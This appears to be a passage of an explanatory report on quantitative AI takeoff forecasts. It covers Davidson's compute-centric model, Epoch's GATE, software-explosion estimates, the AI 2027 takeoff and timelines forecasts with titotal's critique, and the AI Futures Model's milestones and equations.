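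The full model adds inputs that thinking can't replace. Hardware research needs equipment, and Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers would speed up this research about a hundredfold if they had no extra equipment. Software research needs compute for experiments, and researchers disagree about how much this need would limit progress.

### One pass through the loop

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and spending. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

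Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks. A run of 10³³·⁵ FLOP then automates half of all tasks. If AI also does about six times as much work as the entire human research staff, the formula gives a Y of about 4.

With human effort alone, three months of work would add 6.25% to all past software research and 1.25% to all past hardware research. When Y is 4, the same three months add 25% and 5%. Software then improves by a factor of 1.32 (1.25 to the power of 1.25), and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.28 (1.05 to the power of 5). Spending doubles every three years whether or not AI helps.

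| Growth over three months | People only | First quarter with AI | Second quarter with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.08 times | 1.32 times | 1.32 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.06 times | 1.28 times | 1.33 times |
| Spending | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | 1.06 times |
| Effective compute in the largest run | 1.22 times | 1.79 times | 1.86 times |
| Tasks automated by the end | 52% | 55% | 60% |

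After the first quarter, AI can do 55% of tasks, and more efficient software lets the same chips do about a third more AI work. Together these raise Y to about 5. Software still improves no faster in the second quarter, because the extra work only offsets the fact that ideas have become harder to find. All the acceleration in that quarter comes from hardware, which has better returns. The example leaves out the time needed to manufacture new chips, which would delay this acceleration.

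In the full model, human investment also grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks and investors "wake up" to its value. The largest training run's share of the world's chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI never helps and five if it does. He also ran 10,000 simulations with different parameters, which gave a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. After allowing for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deployment, he kept the median at three years but widened that range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

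Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation. By then there would be enough compute to run a vast number of AI researchers, and he thought the first doubling of software efficiency would take a month or less. He allowed that slow experiments or months-long training runs could delay this. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but not safe. This last stage is the least developed part of the model. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson never claimed the model describes progress after full automation well.

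### What later data did to the dates

The date of about 2040 is the AI Futures Project's figure for the model with Davidson's own settings. His published results include a median of 2043 from the simulations and a date of 2044 from the best-guess run. The best-guess date was about five years earlier when he assumed that companies could make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

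Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Most measurements of software progress in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years, but he followed Cotra in using two and a half years, which he called conservative. At that rate, software would become about five times as efficient from 2020 to 2026, compared with about 730 times at the threefold yearly growth estimated by Genewein and colleagues. The difference is a factor of nearly 140, or about half of the 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

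This explains much of the move to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The errors were in the growth rates that Davidson fed into the model, so this doesn't test the feedback loop. A test would require measuring how much research speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks.

### GATE adds an economy

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers can change the parameters. Epoch AI then built a larger model of its own, *GATE* (2025), which keeps the compute requirement and the gap. Between the start of the gap and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

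$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\left(1 - \frac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where C is effective training compute, adjusted for how long the AI can think, T is the amount needed for full automation and Δ is the width of the gap in factors of ten. The starting share, f₀, is whatever makes the model match current spending on compute. With a gap of four, each tenfold increase in C automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start.

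In Davidson's model, investment growth is an assumption. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's long-run welfare. If automation raises output, there is more to invest, which pays for more automation. The planner also decides how to split compute between training and running "digital workers". Expanding too fast raises costs, because chip suppliers can't keep up.

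GATE's research equations use dollars spent, so AI helps research by making the economy richer, not by doing research tasks directly. The default settings imply that each doubling of spending on software research eventually brings only 0.44 doublings of efficiency, compared with 1.25 for each doubling of research labour. With a return that low, software alone can't produce explosive growth.

In GATE, the gain from automation also depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. With the model's default ρ of −0.65, automating half of all tasks with unlimited AI labour raises the economy's total labour input 5.8-fold if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, but only 2.9-fold if they can't.

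With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. That is close to the updated dates from Davidson's model, but the agreement is weak evidence because both models use the same kind of compute requirement. Unless the user switches on uncertainty, GATE's planner also has perfect foresight, which real investors lack.

### How large a software explosion could be

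In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden study AI progress after AI has taken over all AI research. They hold compute fixed, so that only software improves. Their central estimate of r, the return on research effort, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so the range also includes cases where progress fizzles out.

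The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes one month, as Davidson expected in 2023, and software has no upper limit.

| Value of r | Second doubling | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 months | About 1,500 years |
| 1.2 | 0.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 months | 2.5 months |

At the recent rate of tenfold improvement a year, a thousandfold improvement equals three years of progress. Davidson and Houlden think a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

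If r is 1.2 and software has no upper limit, ten years of progress would take nine months, less than three months longer than the thousandfold improvement. The chance of such a large explosion therefore depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that it could improve by about 12 factors of ten. They suppose that the first AI as good as top humans takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, would reduce that by five factors of ten, and they guess that another seven might be possible beyond the brain's efficiency.

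Those last seven factors are mostly opinion. Davidson interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the brain and asked others to review the results. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that the range for the limits was too narrow. Davidson agreed that the criticism was fair and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. The 20% is therefore less secure than the 60%, which requires only three of the 12 factors. The AI Futures Project prefers to model improvements in research taste directly, and its model also allows for growth in compute.

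### Three feedback loops

The takeoff could continue even if a software explosion stalls. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could help to make better AI in three ways, by improving software, designing better chips, or building more chips. The figures below are their rough estimates of the probability that each of these feedback loops would speed up by itself once AI had taken over the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

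| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of speeding up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

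They expect AI to take over software work first, then chip research, then factory construction. AI companies have data on their own work and can test software entirely on computers. Chip research depends on specialists who pass their knowledge on in person, and its experiments need physical equipment. Building factories requires capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

The later loops are slower to start but more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of research on chips has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That return is far higher than the return on software research, though Davidson and colleagues expect it to fall as chips approach physical limits and when only the thinking part of research increases. The production loop can grow without new discoveries. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, doubling the number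 of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The earlier loops would probably still be running when the later ones began, so together they have a higher chance of accelerating and more room for improvement than any one loop alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90% chance for all three loops. The total room for improvement is about 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold if machines in space could capture all the sun's energy.

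They describe three plausible paths. On the gradual path, neither software nor chip design is enough, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as robots build more factories. On the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows, and progress doesn't accelerate again until there are new chips or factories. On the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before the software gains run out. They consider a takeoff within days, which Bostrom had thought possible, very unlikely because compute is limited and training a new model takes months.

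The path also affects who controls the result. A software explosion could happen inside a single company, most likely in the United States. An explosion that depends on new factories would involve many more companies and countries, and would favour those that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

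## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast of April 2025

Davidson measured progress by the share of the world's cognitive work that AI could do, whereas the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario mostly uses milestones for work inside one leading AI company. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the scenario's research supplements, estimates that going from AI that does all the company's coding to superintelligence would take about a year. It assumes that the coding AI arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story.

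The team wrote the story before doing most of the calculations. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explains that the takeoff forecast helped set the spacing of the milestones, but was mainly a record of reasoning the team had already used. Moving the takeoff to another year would have meant rewriting much of the scenario. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing. It had moved later by the time they published, though the team still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year.

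### The four milestones

| Milestone | Definition in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Meets the same speed and copy requirements, but for everything the best human researcher does, including choosing experiments. |
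| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Meets the same requirements, and its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Has the same two-to-one lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task, with the median taken across the whole profession. |

The 30-times speed is the rate at which an SC completes tasks, so a task that takes the best coder 30 hours takes an SC one hour, however fast it "thinks". The copies must also cover the specialities of the company's other top coders. An SC may have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running, so people would still direct the research.

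The requirement to run many copies makes these milestones harder to reach than "as good as the best human" suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of ten million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2027. They calculated that 5% of this computing power could run about 200,000 copies of an SAR, which would do as much work as 50,000 of the best human researchers working at 30 times normal speed.

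For SIAR and ASI, a "lead" means a number of doublings. If the best researcher is four times as good as the median one, the lead is two doublings. An SIAR would then be four doublings above the best researcher, or 16 times as good.

### How 118 years become one

The human-only time is how long the company's people would need to build an SAR if the company had an SC but couldn't use it for research. In this thought experiment, the company keeps the same number of researchers and the same chips, and can't do a larger training run than the one that produced the SC. The speedup is how many weeks of software progress without AI help equal one week with it.

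| Milestone | Speedup | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | 80% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | March 2027, assumed | |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

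At a constant speedup of 5, the four human-only years between SC and SAR would take 0.8 years. At 25 they would take 0.16. The simulation raises the speedup exponentially from one value to the other as the work gets done, which gives a time of

$$t = \frac{H}{s_1} \times \frac{1 - s_1/s_2}{\ln(s_2/s_1)}$$

where H is the human-only time and s₁ and s₂ are the speedups at the start and end of the stage. For SC to SAR, this comes to 0.4 years. The median in the simulation is about 0.3, because 15% of the runs skip the stage altogether.

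The same formula gives 0.3 years from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 years, or about two months, from SIAR to ASI. Human researchers would need 95 years for that last stage, far longer than for any other.

The three medians add up to about nine months, so ASI would arrive in December 2027, as in the scenario. The simulation's median is later, April 2028, because a stage can be many years longer than its median but at most a few months shorter.

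The date for ASI is extremely uncertain. At least a tenth of the runs don't reach it this century, because work that would take humans alone a million years still takes centuries at a speedup of 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress slowing that much if training compute never grew. The forecast doesn't account for companies continuing to buy chips.

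But the forecast also treats the speedups as known exactly. Halving all of them would double the length of every stage, and the intervals in the table don't account for that possibility.

### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the four years by considering why the first superhuman coder (SC) might not also be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They give a 15% chance that it will be, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and because research might need little that a superb coder lacks.

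In the forecast, the more likely case, at 55%, is that the SC simply hasn't had the right training. The company would then have to build new training tasks, such as replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. People could finish this work in about two years if the tasks needed no more compute than the SC's own training. If the tasks needed much more, because the AI had to practise running large projects, making training efficient enough would take about five years.

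The remaining 30% is for a scientific problem. Researchers may need to learn from far fewer examples than coders do, and current methods might not allow that. Checking whether code passes its tests is also easier than checking whether a study advances the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guess about five years, noting that game-playing AI overcame several such barriers in roughly a decade.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast argues against a gap of several decades between the SC and the SAR because most obstacles large enough to rule out an SAR in 2027 would also have ruled out an SC in March 2027, and the forecast assumes that the SC exists. This is reasonable, but it makes the four-year estimate depend on an early SC, so someone who expects coding to be automated in 2040 can't simply use the same estimate.

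Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated how long this stage would take. Their combined median was 0.55 years, nearly twice as long, with an upper estimate of 2.1 years.

### From the best human to an SIAR

No one has yet improved an AI that was already better than every human researcher, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from the human range. They assume that the abilities of OpenBrain's researchers follow a lognormal distribution, in which equal steps are equal ratios of ability, and that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the AI's ability by the same factor.

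They put the research done by the time AI matches the company's median researcher at ten years' worth, measured at the 2025 rate. They guess that people would need another five years to reach an SAR, which brings the total to 15, or 1.5 times as much. An SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as that researcher is above the median one, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

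$$15 \times \left(\frac{15}{10}\right)^2 - 15 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

The result depends heavily on the guess of five years, for which their 80% interval is 1 to 25.

| Human-only time from the median researcher to an SAR | Human-only time from an SAR to an SIAR |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 5 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | 60 years |
| 25 years | 394 years |

The method also implies a value for r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is 0.58 doublings. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this step would raise the speedup about fivefold. That is 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If the step took 10 years instead of five, r would be 2.3.

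Davidson's central estimate of r is only 1.2. He mostly measures how much less compute new methods need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also count how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new model, which could be far larger. They say, for example, that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but they think that isn't enough. Their argument is a good reason to expect r to be higher than estimates based on efficiency data, but it doesn't show that r is 4. That figure comes from the guesses of ten and five years.

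The step from SIAR to ASI uses the same formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an SIAR needs a bit less than one more improvement like the one from SAR to SIAR to get far enough ahead of the whole field of AI research. They add about half an improvement for becoming equally good at everything else, since they expect much of its skill to transfer, and settle on a total of 1.5. The median values give about 80 years, and the full simulation gives 95.

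### Where the speedups come from

An SC would write code about 100 times as fast as the company's staff, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the overall speedup by listing the ways abundant coding would get more out of the same chips and multiplying their effects. They then do the same for an SAR.

| Effect | From an SC | Further effect of an SAR |
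|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from greater ability | | 1.5 to 5 |
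| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined speedup | 5.8 | 417, including the SC's 5 |

The first row is the least obvious. Suppose the best team has a fifth of the company's compute. Giving it all of the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If writing that code took almost no time, the extra compute could make the team nearly five times as fast.

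Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 5.8 to 5, but they set the 417 aside because it "feels too high". If they had used 417 and kept the same tenfold rise in the next stage, going from SAR to SIAR would have taken about a week instead of three and a half months.

They replaced it with 25, which they reached in two other ways. In one, they imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast with the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because leading companies do more compute-intensive work. For a thirtieth of the compute they extrapolated to 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the guesses.) Extrapolating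 from the poll's 60% would have given 14.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast then multiplies the 7 by 3 to account for 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 to account for all of them being as good as the best. It cuts the result roughly in half, to 26, because the researchers share blind spots.

The other route starts from interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked how much faster AI would progress if each colleague had 30 copies working 30 times as fast, and their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the effect on software alone, because about half of AI progress comes from compute. They then multiply by 2.5 to account for making everyone as good as the best, and get 24.

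Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised at how well the two results agreed, but both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, while the two forecasters had expected 4. Because real companies already employ some of the best people, the forecasters counted only half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which meant taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

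The speedups for the last two milestones depend on the survey even more. When the same people considered only research taste, not engineering, their median was 3.25. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, so its speedup is about 10 times as large (3.25 squared), or 250. The takeoff forecast puts the distance from SIAR to ASI at about 1.25 tenfold improvements of this kind. That would multiply the speedup by 18, but the forecast reduces this to 8 for expected diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

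Much of the forecast rests on the impressions of eight friends, which are weak evidence. No company has ever had a staff in which everyone was as good as its best researcher, so the respondents had to imagine the result. The step to 250 also assumes that gains continue at the same rate above the human range, where Kokotajlo and Lifland believe there is much room for improvement.

The speedup of 5 for an SC has a different weakness, which is that it comes from multiplying separate estimates, as the 417 did. When the five employees estimated the separate effects, the product likewise came out high, averaging 14, almost three times their direct estimate of the total speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that this is a reason to go below 5, but say an SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which they hadn't counted. They reject the argument from Amdahl's law, that the tasks AI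 doesn't speed up must limit the total speedup, on the grounds that better-chosen experiments would make every task more valuable.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

A separate model, in Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), supports the starting date by estimating in two ways when an SC will arrive. The simpler method extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025 to the level an SC would need. Lifland's median estimate of that level is ten years of work, and Jurkovic's is six weeks. The other method estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the ways real work is harder. With Lifland's settings, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. His overall forecast was 2030, because he expected factors left out of the models to cause delays.

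In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model, mainly of the shape of its time horizon curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, even without AI speeding up research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, and the horizon then becomes infinite. The starting point hardly affects the calculated time to reach a horizon of ten working years.

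| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

The model gives almost the same date for an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, so its forecast depends little on the current horizon. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

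The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed that many curves fit the data and that its original case for the superexponential curve was underdeveloped. It defended the curve mostly on conceptual grounds. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Long tasks also draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little more skill to manage a two-year one. To the objection about nanosecond horizons, the group replied that an AI starting so far back should also start with a longer doubling time.

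That deals with the nanosecond case, but the 10% figure is still a judgement. Lifland later tried to estimate it from his own experience of coding projects. He estimated that each doubling is 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. New data didn't settle the question either. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forecast's starting point. That implies a doubling time of seven months if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, and four months if measured from the forecast's publication.

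titotal also found that the model relied less on data than it appeared to. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves. The authors replied that the curve had informed those dates. They conceded that this part of the model added little, and dropped it from the next version.

The most serious error was in the code that interpolates AI's speedup of research, from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when an SC arrives. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole speedup and gave 3.06. When titotal ran the model backwards, it produced speedups below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had been slowing research down. This error alone made the median nine months earlier.

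These corrections, along with fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller fixes, moved the time horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. They also admitted that a graph on the AI 2027 website showed a simplified curve instead of the model's output, and that the code for the curve contained a mistake.

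The 27-month correction is more than twice as long as the whole takeoff that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, but it changes only when the takeoff begins, not how long it lasts. Interpolating the gain instead of the whole multiplier makes very little difference once speedups are large. The stage from SC to SAR would take 0.41 years instead of 0.40. However, titotal's complaint about weak evidence also applies to the takeoff forecast, which isn't based on any trend line.

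titotal concluded that people shouldn't make life decisions on the basis of models with neither strong theory nor a record of fitting the data. The authors replied that some decisions require a view on AI timelines anyway. A person who spends years and a lot of money on law school is betting that lawyers will still have work afterwards. In their words, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They have since added a notice to both forecasts that these rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

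### How the scenario has compared with events

AI 2027 contains predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare how far each measure had moved with how far they had predicted in their scenario that it would move. In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse guide.

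| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches an SC on the scenario's date, but only 66% of the pace of the faulty curve on the website. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were also accurate. AI agents appeared in mid-2025 but did not become widely used as personal assistants, while coding agents quickly became popular with programmers.

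By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They thought the scenario's description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government has by then merged the country's leading AI projects and made chips a priority, and OpenBrain can protect itself against the best criminal hackers, but neither had happened. The largest numerical miss was on public concern, since the survey question they had chosen showed no rise in public attention to AI.

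Other forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected far too little. AI researchers also expected too little, but their forecasts were closer. Among the groups he compares, mostly the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only by a little.

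The grades provide little evidence about the takeoff forecast itself, because its first stage hasn't begun. Progress on the most relevant measure, how much AI speeds up software research, is much further behind the scenario than progress on the other measures. This is partly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 is roughly what they had originally estimated for the beginning of the year.

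At a pace of 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if everything took longer by the same proportion. After adjusting for the slower future growth they expected in compute and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030. AI would be able to replace a company's coding staff by mid-2027 at the 75% pace they estimated in the summer, and by early 2028 at a 60% pace. This milestone is easier to reach than an SC, because by then they had dropped the requirement for 30 times the speed and number of copies.

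## The AI Futures Model: automated coding, automated research and superintelligence

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its AI 2027 forecasts with a single model, the AI Futures Model. The old timelines model stopped when AI could do all of a company's coding, and the old takeoff forecast started from an assumed date for that event. The new model covers the whole path with one set of equations, so a guess about how fast AI is improving today also affects the length of the takeoff. It also allows for the company buying more chips during the takeoff, which the old takeoff forecast didn't.

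In the model, AI first takes over the company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in research taste, which completes the automation of research. From there AI improves itself without human help until its abilities level off at the limits of intelligence. This takes months in some simulations, but in others progress stops accelerating and AI can't reach superintelligence until the company has many more chips.

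### Definitions and compute budgets

| Milestone | Definition | Compute it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Without any people, does as much coding as the company's human coders would do without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Qualifies as an AC, and has research taste as good as a staff in which everyone matched the company's best researcher | 1% for research taste, besides the 5% for coding |
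| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Qualifies as an AC, and its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | The same as an SAR |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Half of the country's AI compute, which must be enough for any 10% of those jobs at once |
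| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | With the same preparation, could do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional | |

Each definition applies to an AI hypothetically dropped into the present day, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. Bostrom's decision to fix his baselines at 2014 levels had the same effect.

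An AC is easier to build than the superhuman coder (SC) of AI 2027 because it only has to match what the human staff would produce. It still has to cover everything they do, including the tasks that are hardest for AI. Neither an AC nor the new SAR needs 30 times the speed and number of copies. The model also now measures an SAR's research taste separately from its coding.

The AI Futures Project also describes these two milestones in terms of choices a company would make. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AC exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues say an SAR exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. People could still be useful at either milestone. For example, a company with an AC might get more done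 by keeping its engineers.

The model measures the lead of an SIAR or ASI in standard deviations. It uses a hypothetical, unlimited pool of researchers drawn from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths. It converts the percentage of this pool that the AI would beat to standard deviations above the median, using a normal distribution. The company's best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An SIAR has to be another 6.2 above that, or 9.3 in all, a level that only about one in 10²⁰ of the hypothetical researchers would reach.

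In Lifland's settings, the best researcher's taste is 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies that value by 3.7 again. An SIAR's taste would be worth about 51 times the median researcher's (3.7 cubed), or 14 times the best researcher's. The model also limits taste, which makes its actual figures somewhat lower. The multiplication rule is much the same as the one the forecasters used in 2025, when they counted leads in doublings. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues so far above any real person's ability.

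The standard for ASI also depends on who counts as the median professional. A small profession that selects its members carefully would have a higher median than a large one that takes almost anyone. To avoid this difference, the AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, was trained for each job, and defines the median professional as the median of that group.

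### How coding and taste speed up research

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at some finite level of capability. Thomas Kwa, who built a reduced version of the model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. But if the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would never be able to do all coding tasks.

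The model combines coding tasks with the same type of formula as Davidson's, but sets ρ to −2 instead of −0.5, so a surplus on one task makes up even less for a shortage on another. If AI automated half the tasks and could do unlimited work on them, coding output would rise 2.8-fold, compared with eightfold at Davidson's value. The model then takes the square root of coding labour, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so a hundred times as much labour makes coding ten times as fast.

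Faster coding is only useful if the company has chips to run the experiments. The number of experiments it can carry out, X, depends on both:

$$X = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

C is the compute for experiments, adjusted for diminishing returns, and L is coding speed. Both start at 1. α sets how much compute matters, and ρ is about −0.15. The forecasters estimate that with the same chips and unlimited coding labour, research would go between 2 and 201 times as fast (90% interval). If the figure is 20, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, coding ten times as fast makes X only 2.1 times as large, and coding a hundred times as fast makes it 3.9 times as large.

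Research effort is X multiplied by the company's average research taste, T. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to a version of Jones's formula:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X$$

Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how well the next AI codes and chooses experiments.

AI raises the average taste by replacing the researchers it can outdo, starting with the weakest, so the average hardly moves until AI is about as good as a typical researcher. With a median of 1 and a best researcher at 3.7, the average for an all-human staff is about 1.1. An SAR would raise the average to 3.7, making research about 3.4 times as fast on top of any gain from coding. This may overstate the gain, because a plain average doesn't account for how the best human researchers set the direction of everyone else's work.

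The time from AC to SAR therefore depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that. In the model, AI's taste improves alongside its coding. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model projected that AI would match the median company researcher's taste in May 2030, when it would be making coding about ten times as fast. He thought that sounded about right, but said he would rather have based it on a measured trend in coding speed.

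### Why the superhuman coder moved five years later

The AI Futures Project ran the new model and the AI 2027 model with Lifland's median settings and compared when each reached an SC, the milestone they share. The AI 2027 model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if it wasn't. The new model gave December 2031. Its settings also assume that doublings get easier, so the fairer comparison is with January 2027, a difference of about five years.

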